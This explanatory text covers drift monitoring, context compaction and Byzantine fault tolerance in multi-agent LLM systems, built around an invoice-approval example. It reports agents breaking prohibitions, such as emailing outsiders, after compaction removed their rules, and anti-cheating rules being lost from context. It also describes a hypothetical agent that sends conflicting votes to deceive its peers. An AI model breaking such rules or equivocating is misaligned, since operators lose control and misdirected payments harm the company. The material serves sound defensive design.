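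| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of output, new kinds of error, human interventions |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index is a weighted sum of four averages, one for each group of three measures. Rath calculates it over windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it is below 0.75 in three windows in a row.

Rath does not justify the choice of weights, although they determine which failures set off the alarm. If coordination fell to 0 while the other groups stayed at 1, the index would be 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75. The alarm goes off only below 0.75, so it would miss this failure. Human intervention counts for only a third of its group, so if its score alone fell to 0, the index would still be about 0.93. Operators who use the index should therefore also watch the twelve measures separately.

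The alarm is also slow. If the windows do not overlap, three of them take 150 interactions, which is more than the 127 in the median workflow in Rath's simulation.

More seriously, the index rewards resemblance to the first 20 interactions, so an agent that switches to a better tool loses points. Agents that copy each other's verdicts score higher for agreement, so the invoice cascade that began with B's mistake could improve the coordination score. Answer similarity would have been equally misleading in Şenol's experiment, where it rose as accuracy collapsed. The index is more useful for deciding when to investigate than for deciding whether an agent is doing its job.

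### Telling drift from other changes

Before correcting an agent, the operator should rule out other explanations for the change. The fixed test cases help if the company gives them to both a copy of A with all its notes and a fresh agent with the same instructions but no history.

| Fresh agent on test cases | Copy of A on test cases | A's live work | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Worse | Worse | Drift from accumulated notes |
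| Worse | Worse | Worse | New model version, or a change to the prompt or tools |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Worse | Different or harder work |

Each agent should take the test several times, because a single run may go wrong by chance. The wording of the cases has to stay the same, because language models are sensitive to small changes in prompt wording, as Reid and colleagues note. The company should also store the model version with every result. If the old version is still available, running A's saved notes through it will show whether an update caused the decline.

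Harder work can look like drift. Suppose A gets 2% of simple invoices and 10% of complex ones wrong. If three quarters of the invoices are simple, its overall error rate is 4%. If the share of simple invoices falls to half, the rate rises to 6% and the cumulative-sum test raises an alarm in the sixth week, although A is as accurate as before on each type. Tracking separate error rates for simple and complex invoices avoids this false alarm. Şenol compared accuracy at the same level of difficulty and found it was 12 points lower in the second half of a conversation than in the first.

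When the company changes the task itself, it has to update the expected answers too. Otherwise, an agent that correctly follows the new rule will fail the old test.

### Reminders and structured replies

The easiest correction is to restate the goal. Dongre and colleagues had models play customers in simulated conversations and reminded them of their goal at turns four and seven. Divergence from a reference model fell by 6% to 12%, and the average score given by a judging model rose by 16% to 27%. Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 2.7 to 3.4 out of 5. Some models began to drift again after a reminder. In a separate rewriting task, Llama-3.1-70B's divergence was estimated to settle at a slightly higher level with reminders than without.

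Reminders can also disrupt a conversation. When Shekkizhar and colleagues refreshed each agent's role every few turns to curb echoing, the exchanges became disordered. Clearer instructions at the start did not solve the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed at a high rate when some prompts explicitly told the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue.

Structured replies worked better. The researchers required each agent to fill in two fields, one for its role and one for its message, and passed only the message to the other agent. The extra field adds only a few words to each reply. Echoing fell to about 9% across 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier average for all models, because technical problems with the format prevented the researchers from testing Gemini models, which had echoed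 most.

### Repairing a debate

For debates between agents, Becker and colleagues built a judge that compares the answers from two consecutive rounds and decides whether the newer one is worse. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the judge was right 91% of the time, but only 15% of its alarms were correct, because real drift was rare. The published figures imply roughly 24 cases of drift in every 1,000 checks, of which the judge would detect 14 while raising 78 false alarms.

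The researchers also tested two repairs on the same questions. To measure the repairs separately from the judge, they used the known correct answers to decide when to intervene. Without a repair, an average of 49 out of 373 debates drifted. Feedback from an additional agent reduced this to about 40 (a 19% drop), and repeating the bad round reduced it to about 36 (27%). The paper's headline figure of 31% is for weaker agents.

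In normal use the correct answers are not known, so the judge has to trigger the repair. Although the judge raised many false alarms, combining it with feedback helped. Over seven rounds, agents based on Qwen2-7B lost 0.1 points of accuracy with both, compared with 3.7 points without help. For Llama-3.1-70B, repeating the round cut the loss from 4.7 to 2.6 points. The judge and feedback together used 8.5% more computing than an ordinary debate. Stopping after the first round would use less computing, but would lose the improvement that longer discussion brought in 4% to 38% of debates, depending on the task.

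### Baseline examples and rerouting

Rath simulated three corrections. The first condenses the agents' memory every 50 turns. The second sends work to the more stable agents and resets those that drift by clearing their context and restarting them from their original prompts. The third adds examples from the baseline period to an agent's prompt, and adds more the further the agent has drifted.

Over 200 simulated interactions, the index fell from 0.94 to 0.67 without any correction. It ended at 0.81 with condensed memory, 0.84 with rerouting, 0.86 with baseline examples and 0.89 with all three. Rath reports these results as drift reductions of 52%, 63%, 70% and 82%. Each percentage is the share of the 0.27-point fall that the correction avoided, not a reduction in errors. Baseline examples also have a built-in advantage, because they make an agent's output resemble the baseline, which raises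 the index. They will also reinforce any bad habit the baseline contains.

Together, the three corrections increased computing by 23% and median completion time by 9% in the simulation. Rerouting also requires other agents with the right skills and enough spare capacity, and a reset discards anything useful the agent had learned.

### Clearing and condensing context

There is better evidence that removing old context can help. In another experiment, Şenol gave models 48 mathematics problems in instalments. GPT-4o mini solved 90% when it saw only the user's messages, but 69% when it also saw its own earlier replies. The smaller Mistral-7B solved 35% and 6%, respectively.

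In the 100-turn conversations, Şenol replaced the full history with a short, correct record of the current state, such as the stock in each warehouse. Accuracy was 52 to 59 points higher than with the full history, and by the last turn the prompt was a few hundred tokens long instead of tens of thousands. A separate program calculated the record exactly, so a summary written by the model would probably help less. For invoice agent A, the equivalent would be a checked list of approved exceptions in place of its own notes.

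Which parts of an agent's history an operator can safely delete depends on the model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search test by 29%. In the paper's own tests, where agents tried to reproduce research papers, clearing them made little difference. Removing the earlier reasoning before a summary cut GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not lower Claude Opus 4.6's score.

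Compaction, which condenses an agent's context, can cause the agent to fail a task that was going well. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) condensed the context partway through successful runs and asked models to finish them. Claude Opus 5, the best of twelve models, succeeded 68.5% of the time, and the average was 56.7%. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation, since an agent that succeeds once may not succeed again even with its full history. Salle and colleagues found that the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when compaction happened earlier and more often. They suggest that agents could recover most of the lost information from files they had saved.

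Rules are harder to recover because they often exist only in the context. In the same study, a programming task came with three rules against cheating. On average, about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, asked agents to do something that a rule prohibited, such as emailing a person outside the company. Seven models never broke a rule while it was visible, but did so in 30% of cases after one compaction. The test always included a forbidden request, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of everyday violations.

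When Chen stored the rules separately and put them back after every compaction, violations returned to zero. This took only about 47 tokens. Rules did not need this protection if they were in a system prompt that the software left out of compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a tool that finds users' conditions in a conversation and keeps them apart from the summary. A company that condenses agent A's notes should likewise keep the 2% limit on overcharges apart from the summary.

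## How many Byzantine agents can a group tolerate?

The tests for drift compare an agent with its own past, so they would miss what G did in the invoice vote. G sent "pay" to three agents and "hold" to three others, and each recipient saw one ordinary message. The recipients have to compare what they received to find the conflict, and some of them may lie about that too. Without signed messages, a group of n agents can tolerate f Byzantine agents only if n ≥ 3f + 1, so seven agents can tolerate two.

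### The Byzantine generals problem

In 1980, Pease and colleagues required the honest processors' shared list of values to contain the correct entry for every honest processor. In 1982, Lamport and colleagues reduced this to a problem with a single sender. A commander sends an order to the other generals, called lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

1. All honest lieutenants follow the same order.
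2. If the commander is honest, every honest lieutenant follows the order that the commander sent.

In the invoice network, each of the seven agents would take a turn as commander and send its verdict to the rest. If both conditions hold every time, all honest agents have the same seven verdicts and find the same majority. G can still vote for the wrong result, but the others will all count the same vote from G.

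### Why three agents cannot cope with one liar

Suppose A is the commander and B and C are the lieutenants. A sends each of them an order, and then B and C tell each other what they received. B has "pay" from A, but C reports that A ordered "hold". There are two possible explanations:

- **C is lying.** A honestly sent "pay" to both, so the second condition requires B to pay.
- **A is lying.** A sent "pay" to B and "hold" to C, and C is reporting this truthfully.

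B receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to act the same way. Since B must pay if C is the liar, it also pays if A is the liar. By the same reasoning, C must hold whenever A orders it to hold, whatever B reports. So if A is the liar, B pays and C holds, which breaks the first condition. Roughgarden (2021) explains the intuition in lecture notes, saying that an honest agent may be able to tell that one of the other two is lying, but not which one.

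Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often lead to errors in this field. Pease and colleagues had already given a rigorous proof, which covers protocols with any number of rounds. *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* (Katz, 2021) gives a shorter proof. In it, B and C run some protocol with two copies of A. One copy has the order "pay" and talks to B, while the other has the order "hold" and talks to C. The two copies also exchange messages, and each treats the other as its missing lieutenant.

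B and C can't distinguish this arrangement from a normal run in which A is Byzantine and plays both copies, so they must reach the same decision. But B also can't distinguish it from a run in which A honestly orders "pay" and C is Byzantine, so B must pay. By the same reasoning, C must hold. These requirements contradict each other, so no such protocol exists.

Three agents cannot tolerate one liar, and this result extends to larger groups. Suppose a protocol let six agents tolerate two liars. Three agents could then run it by each playing two of the six parts. One liar among the three would control only two parts, so the protocol would still work and three agents could tolerate one liar, which is impossible. The same argument rules out every group with n ≤ 3f. Lamport and colleagues also show that accepting approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of agents needed. Generals who only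 need to attack within ten minutes of one another still need 3f + 1.

### Why four agents can

Lamport and colleagues call unsigned messages "oral" because the sender controls their entire content. In their oral-messages algorithm for four agents, A sends an order to B, C and D. Each of the three tells the other two what it received, then follows the majority of the three values it now has. If a message is missing, the recipient uses a default order, such as "hold".

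Suppose A lies, and sends "pay" to B and C but "hold" to D.

| Agent | Order from A | Reports from the others | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | pay | C: pay, D: hold | pay |
| C | pay | B: pay, D: hold | pay |
| D | hold | B: pay, C: pay | pay |

D abandons the order it received directly from A. Whatever A sends, the three honest lieutenants hold the same three values, so they choose the same result. If A is honest and D lies, B has "pay" from both A and C, so D's false report can't change the majority.

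With two liars, a single exchange of reports is not enough, because a lying lieutenant can also give different reports to different agents. The seven-agent version therefore treats each report as a new order. Each lieutenant acts as commander for the value it received, and the other lieutenants tell each other what it sent them. Distributing one verdict takes f + 1 = 3 rounds of 6, 30 and 120 messages, for a total of 156. Distributing all seven verdicts takes 1,092 messages. In a group of ten that tolerates three liars, a single verdict takes 3,609.

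Katz describes a more efficient protocol by Berman, Garay and Perry, called phase king, which also tolerates f Byzantine agents if n ≥ 3f + 1. It has f + 1 phases. In each phase the agents exchange votes twice, and then one agent, the king, sends out a value. An agent adopts the king's value unless it has already seen at least n − f agents support its own value. Because f + 1 different agents serve as king, at least one king is honest, and after that king's phase all honest agents have the same value. A later Byzantine king can't divide them again, because each of them now sees enough support for its value to ignore the king.

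For seven agents and a yes-or-no question, phase king takes 270 messages, but its guarantee is weaker than that of a full exchange of verdicts. Honest agents keep their verdict if they all start with the same one, although if they start divided, they may all end up with the verdict that fewer of them favoured.

### What the bound assumes

Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives unaltered and that the recipient knows who sent it and can tell when a message is missing. Detecting a missing message requires a known time limit and clocks that roughly agree. If the link between two agents fails, the others can't tell whether the link or one of the two agents has failed, so a broken link can count as one of the f faulty agents the group can tolerate.

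The algorithms above also assume that every agent can send messages directly to every other. Sparser networks must meet further conditions. The designer must choose f in advance, but the agents never need to find out which of them are lying. The group's membership must also be fixed, because an attacker who could add fake agents could exceed any chosen f. Efron (2026), in *Beyond Worst Case Consensus In The Era Of Blockchains*, relaxes this last assumption by studying agreement among participants who come and go and may pursue their own aims.

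### What signed messages change

The three-agent proof depends on C's ability to invent an order from A. A digital signature removes that ability because it is a code that only A can produce for a given message but anyone can check. C can still withhold A's order, but can't alter it without being caught.

A can still equivocate by signing two different orders. Suppose A sends a signed "pay" to B and a signed "hold" to C, and B and C then forward their orders to each other. Both now have conflicting orders with A's signature, which proves that A is at fault. If both apply the same rule, such as "hold if the orders conflict", they reach the same decision. With signatures, three agents can therefore tolerate one liar.

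With several liars, one could show B a second signed order just before the deadline, too late for B to warn C. Lamport and colleagues prevent this by using f + 1 rounds and having every agent add its signature to an order before forwarding it. An order that arrives in the last round must carry f + 1 signatures, so at least one comes from an honest agent, which has already sent the order to everyone else. According to *Reducing Round Complexity of Byzantine Broadcast*, no deterministic protocol (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee a result in fewer than f + 1 rounds.

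Katz stresses that signatures require all agents to have the same list of public keys, the codes they use to check signatures. A signed message must also identify the case it belongs to, or a Byzantine agent could reuse A's signed "pay" from an old invoice. Lamport and colleagues recommend adding a sequence number to each message.

With signatures and reliable time limits, the agents can agree on what one sender said however many of them are Byzantine. Agreement on a verdict that all of them hold a view on still requires an honest majority. Suppose A and B start with "pay" and C and D start with "hold", in a group that is meant to tolerate two Byzantine agents:

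- If C and D are Byzantine but behave like honest agents that favour "hold", the honest agents A and B both started with "pay", so they must pay.
- If A and B are Byzantine but behave like honest agents that favour "pay", C and D must hold.
- If all four are honest, A and B see the same messages as when C and D are Byzantine, so they pay. C and D hold for the same reason, and the group is divided.

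With signatures, Katz gives the limit as f < n/2, so fewer than half the agents can be Byzantine. For the seven invoice agents, signatures would raise the limit from two Byzantine agents to three, as long as messages arrive on time. Signatures would make no difference against four Byzantine agents, because each agent signs only its own verdict and the four would have a majority of the votes without needing to equivocate.

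### Counting quorums

If messages can be late, an agent can't wait for everyone to reply, but it can wait for a quorum, a fixed number of matching replies. With seven agents and f = 2, the quorum can be at most five, because the two Byzantine agents may never reply.

Suppose five of the seven agents support "pay" and five support "hold". At least 10 − 7 = 3 agents must then have supported both. At most two agents are Byzantine, so at least one of those three is honest. But an honest agent never supports both verdicts, so the two quorums can't both exist.

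With six agents, a quorum could have at most four members. Two quorums of four may share only two agents, and both could be Byzantine. In general, two quorums of n − f agents share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members. This overlap must exceed f, which again gives n > 3f. If agents can crash but never lie, the quorums need to share only one agent, so 2f + 1 agents are enough.

Pease and colleagues used a similar count in their 1980 proof. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) was the first study of quorums for data stores whose servers can be Byzantine. If a reader has no signature to check a stored value against, two quorums need a larger overlap, in which honest servers outnumber Byzantine ones. The overlap must then contain at least 2f + 1 servers, which requires n ≥ 4f + 1, or nine servers for f = 2.

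### Why agreement can stall without time limits

Quorums prevent conflicting decisions, but they don't guarantee that the agents ever reach a decision. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous network if even one agent may crash. This holds even if no agent lies and every message eventually arrives, because the agents can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one.

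The proof first shows that some starting positions leave the outcome open. Eight positions run from "all seven favour hold" to "all seven favour pay", with one agent's verdict changing at each step. If every position had a fixed outcome, the outcome would switch from "hold" to "pay" between two neighbouring positions that differ only in, say, D's verdict. But if D crashes before it sends anything, the other six can't tell these two positions apart and must decide the same way in both. So at least one of the two outcomes was not fixed.

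The proof then shows that the outcome can stay undecided. Suppose it depended on which of two messages arrived first. If they go to different agents, the group reaches the same state in either order. If both go to D, the other six must still be able to decide without D, in case it has crashed. They can't tell which message D received first, so they reach the same decision either way, and the order can't have determined the outcome. Fischer and colleagues use this to construct an endless run in which every message arrives but the group never decides.

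The problem arises from a crash or a long delay at the wrong moment. The result does not mean that protocols usually stall, or that they reach conflicting decisions. The same paper gives a protocol that always succeeds if a majority of the agents are running at the start and none crashes later.

One way round the impossibility result is to assume partial synchrony. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) assumes that messages arrive within a known time limit from some moment onwards, but that the agents don't know when that moment comes. Its protocols are safe throughout and always reach a decision after that moment. The time limit only has to hold for long enough for the protocol to finish. A prize citation from DISC, a distributed computing conference, describes the paper as in many respects the first to suggest a way past the impossibility result.

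The other way is to use randomness. Fischer and colleagues suggest requiring a decision only with probability 1, which means an endless run remains possible but has probability zero. Ben-Or published a protocol of this kind in 1983. In a simplified version, agents that see no clear result each toss a coin and propose the outcome in the next round. Five honest agents all get the same side in a given round with probability 2/2⁵ = 1/16, so the chance that this has not happened after 100 rounds is below 0.2%.

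The minimum group size depends on timing and the type of fault. The table combines the results of Dwork and colleagues with Katz's limit for signed messages.

| Timing | Crashes only | Byzantine, unsigned | Byzantine, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | f + 1 | 3f + 1 | f + 1 to agree on one sender's message, 2f + 1 to agree on a verdict |
| Partially synchronous | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
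| Asynchronous, deterministic | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Under partial synchrony, signatures do not reduce the number of agents needed to tolerate a given number of Byzantine agents. An honest agent may have to act before it has heard from everyone, and proof that another agent signed conflicting messages may arrive too late.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

The invoice agents decide many cases, and the order can matter. If a supplier's budget has room for only one of two invoices, agents that process them in different orders will approve different ones. State machine replication solves this problem. Babay (2020) explains in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that copies of a service, called replicas, go through exactly the same states if they start in the same state and apply the same deterministic updates in the same order. The replicas therefore still have to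 agree on the order.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, presented the first such system that withstands Byzantine replicas without relying on timing for safety. One replica leads and the others check its proposals. With seven replicas, f = 2 and A as leader, the protocol has three phases:

1. **Pre-prepare.** A gives a request the next free number, say 118, and sends this proposal to the other six.
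2. **Prepare.** Each replica that accepts the proposal tells all the others. A replica is "prepared" once it has A's proposal and matching messages from four replicas other than A, which may include itself.
3. **Commit.** Each prepared replica announces this to all the others. A replica carries out the request once it has five matching announcements, including its own, and has finished all requests with lower numbers.

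The client that made the request, such as the company's accounting system, accepts a result once three replicas have sent it. At most two of them can be Byzantine, so at least one is honest.

Suppose A equivocates by assigning number 118 to invoice X in its messages to B, C and D, and to invoice Y in its messages to E and F. G is also Byzantine and supports both invoices. X gets the four messages it needs, from B, C, D and G, but Y gets only three, from E, F and G. The two invoices can't both get enough messages, because each needs the support of at least three honest replicas, and there are only five honest replicas, none of which supports both.

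The commit phase protects this result if the leader changes. After the prepare phase, B may have seen enough support for X when other replicas have not. If A then failed, a new leader might give number 118 to another invoice. But once a replica has five commit messages, at least three honest replicas are prepared for X. Any five replicas that help install a new leader include at least one of those three, which will report X.

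Each replica starts a timer when it learns of a request. If the timer runs out before the replica can carry out the request, it stops following leader A and sends the others a call for a new leader, with proof of every recent request for which it is prepared. B is next in line and takes over when it has calls from four other replicas. B must pass these calls on so the others can check that it has not dropped X. If B fails too, C takes over after a longer wait, and the waiting time doubles with each further change.

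On their own, two Byzantine replicas can't force a change of leader, and they can't lead more than twice in a row. Late messages can stop progress, but Castro and Liskov's protocol guarantees that a reply eventually arrives, as long as delays don't keep growing faster than the waiting times.

### The cost in messages and time

Without a change of leader, seven replicas exchange 6 pre-prepare, 36 prepare and 42 commit messages for each request, 84 in total. A group of n replicas exchanges 2n(n − 1) messages, so traffic grows with the square of the group size.

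| Byzantine replicas tolerated | Group size | Messages per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 7 | 84 |
| 10 | 31 | 1,860 |
| 33 | 100 | 19,800 |

Better engineering can reduce this traffic only so far. *Bounds on information exchange for Byzantine agreement* (Dolev and Reischuk, 1985) proved that the number of messages must grow at least in proportion to n + f², even with signatures. Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine Agreement Needs Quadratic Messages* (2019) describes a similar limit for randomised protocols, which applies if an attacker can take over an agent and delete messages it has already sent. The blockchain Algorand assumes that attackers can't do this.

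Having more agents than the minimum can speed up agreement. Abraham, Nayak and colleagues (2021) showed that, under partial synchrony, committing to an honest leader's proposal requires three rounds when n is between 3f + 1 and 5f − 2, but can be done in two when n is at least 5f − 1. To tolerate two Byzantine agents, a group of seven or eight therefore needs three rounds, while a group of nine needs two.

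Castro and Liskov tested their protocol on a file system with four replicas. An operation that did nothing took 3.35 milliseconds, compared with 0.82 without replication. In a test that copied, read and compiled files, the replicated system was 26% slower than the same software without replication. It was only 3% slower than the standard file system of the time, partly because the standard system had to write some changes to disk before replying, while the replicated one kept them safe by holding several copies. The experiments measured only normal operation, and the code did not yet handle changes of leader.

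### What agreement does not guarantee

All honest agents can agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply a meaningless value, and that their algorithms only ensure that every processor uses the same value. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty leader can send the same wrong value to all replicas, so their replicas must be able to check it by a fixed rule. If someone forges a delivery record, all seven invoice agents can follow the protocol and still pay for goods that never arrived. The company would need a second, independent record, such as a warehouse scan, and the agents would have to agree on the contents of both.

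Byzantine agents can also decide a close vote without equivocating. Suppose three of the five honest invoice agents correctly vote "hold" and two mistakenly vote "pay". Two Byzantine agents can then vote "pay" and carry the decision four to three. Lamport and colleagues accept this because, if loyal generals are almost equally divided, neither plan can be called bad. That is reasonable when both plans are defensible, but paying an invoice for missing goods is wrong even if the honest agents are closely divided.

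Nor does the protocol keep secrets. A single Byzantine replica can leak everything it stores, and agreement among the others doesn't prevent this.

None of the guarantees hold once more than f agents are Byzantine. With three Byzantine agents among seven, two honest agents can see five supporters for "pay" while the other two see five for "hold". Both pairs would then act, with no warning from the protocol. Choosing f therefore requires judging how likely agents are to fail together. If each of the seven has a 5% chance of being Byzantine, independently of the others, the chance that three or more are is about 0.4%. If instead there is a 5% chance that a single flaw makes all seven Byzantine, the group is no safer than one agent.

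Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), say that replication brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated. They suggest using different administrators, locations, configurations and software for the replicas. According to *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about the 1999 paper, separately written software helps less than one might hope because developers tend to make similar mistakes. When agents are built on the same language model, the model itself is an even more direct source of shared faults. Replication does help with errors that strike replicas independently. Castro and Liskov found such a bug while running their own system, which kept working correctly.

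Faults can also accumulate until they exceed f. The 2002 system therefore restores each replica periodically, even if nobody suspects a fault. The limit then applies to the number of replicas that fail within a short window, which can be a few minutes, instead of over the system's lifetime. An attacker who took over one of seven replicas each month would never control three at once.

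## What changes when agents hear only their neighbours?

The seven invoice agents can all message one another, but larger networks seldom work this way. Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, point out that a round takes n(n − 1) messages if every agent writes to every other, but at most nk if each agent listens to only k neighbours. With 100 agents, that means 9,900 messages if all of them write to one another and at most 500 if each listens to five neighbours. Messages between language-model agents often contain reasoning as well as an answer, and the recipient's model has to process all of it, so each extra message adds expense and delay.

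Designers therefore restrict who can write to whom. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes several layouts, including a centralised one, in which agents exchange messages only with a coordinator, and a hybrid one, which adds a few direct links between the other agents. Some methods start with a dense network and thin it out. AgentPrune, for example, removes redundant links to save tokens, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026).

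Agents with fewer links can find it harder to agree, even when none of them lies. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compared layouts with up to 100 language-model agents that could communicate only with direct neighbours. The agents reached consensus consistently only in the all-to-all layout.

### Relaying messages past a liar

When two agents have no direct link, others must relay their messages, and a Byzantine relay can alter them. The number of Byzantine agents a network can tolerate then depends on its connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. A ring has a connectivity of 2, while a centralised system has a connectivity of 1 because removing the coordinator cuts the other agents off from one another.

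Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that a network can reach exact agreement despite f Byzantine agents if and only if it has at least 3f + 1 agents and a connectivity of at least 2f + 1. A ring or a centralised system cannot tolerate even one Byzantine agent, however many agents it has, unless the designer can be sure that certain agents will not lie.

Suppose four agents form a ring in which A and C can reach each other only through B and D. If B tells C that A voted "pay" and D tells C that A voted "hold", C can't tell which relay is lying. An earlier conference paper, *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981), notes that even knowing the liar must be B or D wouldn't help.

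With a connectivity of 2f + 1, any two agents have at least 2f + 1 paths between them that share no relay. The sender sends one copy of its message along each path. The liars can spoil at most f copies, so at least f + 1 arrive intact, and the recipient accepts the value that arrives on f + 1 separate paths. To stop a liar from passing off several forgeries as messages from different paths, each honest relay adds the name of the neighbour that gave it the message, so every forgery carries the name of at least one liar. Dolev shows that the method works even if the agents don't know the layout of the network.

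For the seven invoice agents to tolerate two liars, each needs at least five neighbours. That takes at least 18 of the 21 possible links, so the company would save very little. Tolerating one liar takes at least 11 links. If the agents signed their messages, one honest path would be enough to deliver each message. The connectivity requirement also assumes two-way links. Tseng and Vaidya (2012) note in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* that the requirement isn't necessary in networks with one-way links.

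### Approximate agreement

For some numerical questions, small differences between agents' answers do no harm. Suppose the invoice agents must decide what percentage of the price to withhold for a late delivery. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) sets two conditions for such cases. The honest agents' final values must lie within a chosen distance of one another and within the range of the honest agents' starting values. If the honest agents start between 18% and 24%, none of them may end at 30%. Approximate agreement also suits clocks and sensor readings, but not a choice between "pay" and "hold", which have no midpoint.

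In the simplest approach, repeated averaging, every agent sends its current value to its neighbours each round, then replaces it with the average of its own value and theirs. The values of honest agents in a connected network move closer together, but a single agent that never changes its value can pull all the others' values towards its own.

Suppose six honest agents start with an average of 20, and a seventh always sends 90. If all seven hear one another, the honest agents move to (6 × 20 + 90)/7 = 30 in the first round. Their distance from 90 shrinks by a seventh in every round, so after ten rounds they are at about 75 and still rising.

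Dolev and colleagues avoid this by removing extreme values. In their algorithm, every agent hears from every other agent, drops the f highest and f lowest values, and averages a selection of the rest, where f is the number of liars the agents allow for. With at least 3f + 1 agents, the gap between the highest and lowest honest values at least halves in every round. Seven agents that allow for two liars can therefore narrow a gap of 16 points to one point or less in four rounds. If they allow for only one liar, the gap shrinks to a fifth or less each round, so two rounds are enough.

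A similar algorithm works when message delays have no upper limit. Fischer and colleagues showed that no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement under that condition. The algorithm requires a larger group, with n ≥ 5f + 1. Each agent waits for only n − f values, so two honest agents may average values from different senders.

### The W-MSR rule

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, extended this approach to agents that hear only their neighbours. Their rule, W-MSR (short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), assumes that at most F of an agent's neighbours are Byzantine. In each round, an honest agent takes three steps:

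1. It collects its neighbours' values and compares them with its own.
2. It drops the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own and adopts the result.

The average can give some neighbours more weight than others, but this example uses equal weights for simplicity. Suppose F = 1, agent D holds 20, and its neighbours send 18, 22, 24 and 90. D drops 18 and 90 and moves to (20 + 22 + 24)/3 = 22. Averaging all five values would have moved it to 34.8. D discards 18, an honest value, because it can't tell which of the extremes is false.

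Suppose the liar sends 23 instead of 90. D drops 18 and 24 and moves to (20 + 22 + 23)/3 ≈ 21.7. D keeps the false value and drops two honest ones, but the result is still between 18 and 24, the range of the honest values.

A false value that survives can never take an honest agent outside that range. If the false value is above D's own, D must already have dropped F values that are at least as high. At most F of D's neighbours are Byzantine, and one of them sent the false value, so at least one of the dropped values is honest. The false value therefore can't exceed the highest honest value. The same argument applies to values below D's own.

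LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 agents in which the agent with the most neighbours was the liar. With plain averaging, it pushed the others outside their original range and stopped them from agreeing. With W-MSR, the honest agents converged, though more slowly when about half the links dropped out at random in nine of every ten rounds. But the liar could still steer the group to any value in the honest agents' range by holding that value constant. This matters much more if the honest agents start between 5% and 60% than if they start between 18% and 24%.

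An agent can run the rule knowing only its neighbours' values and F. Self-Anchored Consensus, a protocol by Lee and colleagues, adapts the rule to the written answers of language models. However, W-MSR guarantees only that the honest agents' values get ever closer, not that they become identical. If the invoice agents round to the nearest whole percent, one at 21.4% and another at 21.6% will withhold different amounts. They would need an exact agreement protocol to settle on one figure.

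### Why having many neighbours is not enough

W-MSR keeps honest agents within their original range in any network, but in some networks they never converge. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent is linked to the other three members of its own group and to two members of the other group. Suppose the first group starts at 10, the second starts at 30, and F = 2. Each agent in the first group receives two values of 30 and drops both, and each agent in the second group does the same with two values of 10. No agent ever changes its value, although all eight are honest.

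This network has eight agents and a connectivity of 5, which meets Dolev's conditions for two Byzantine agents. The agents could therefore reach exact agreement by relaying messages along separate paths. W-MSR agents don't relay messages, so a value can spread from one group to the other only through direct links, and each agent has too few links to the other group.

Larger groups can get stuck in the same way. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes a network in which each agent has only one neighbour in the opposite group and discards that neighbour's value. With two all-to-all groups of 50, F = 1 and one such link per agent, every agent would have 50 neighbours and still never change its value.

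LeBlanc and colleagues introduced r-robustness to identify such weak points. A graph is r-robust if, for any two separate non-empty groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its group. The eight-agent network is not 3-robust, because no member of either group of four has more than two neighbours outside its own group. If one agent at 10 had three neighbours at 30, it would drop two of their values, keep the third and move up. The rest of its group would then start to follow.

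### How much robustness W-MSR needs

The F-local model assumes that no honest agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours. It doesn't limit the number of Byzantine agents in the whole network. Suppose 100 agents form a circle, each linked to the two nearest agents on either side. If every fifth agent is Byzantine, the network contains 20 Byzantine agents, but each honest agent has only one among its four neighbours, so F = 1. Whether the honest agents can converge also depends on the robustness of the graph.

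Under the F-local model, W-MSR guarantees convergence if the graph is (2F + 1)-robust. Suppose an honest agent has 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group, all with lower values than its own. It drops F of these values, and at most F of the remaining F + 1 are false, so it keeps at least one honest value from outside the group. A robustness of 2F isn't always enough, since for every F, LeBlanc and colleagues construct a 2F-robust network that fails to converge.

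The exact requirement depends on how many liars there are and whether they equivocate. If the limit applies to the whole network, each agent uses f instead of F when it drops values.

| Limit on liars | What liars may send | Condition for convergence |
|---|---|---|
| F among any honest agent's neighbours | Different values to different neighbours | (2F + 1)-robust is enough; the exact condition is that the honest agents alone form an (F + 1)-robust graph |
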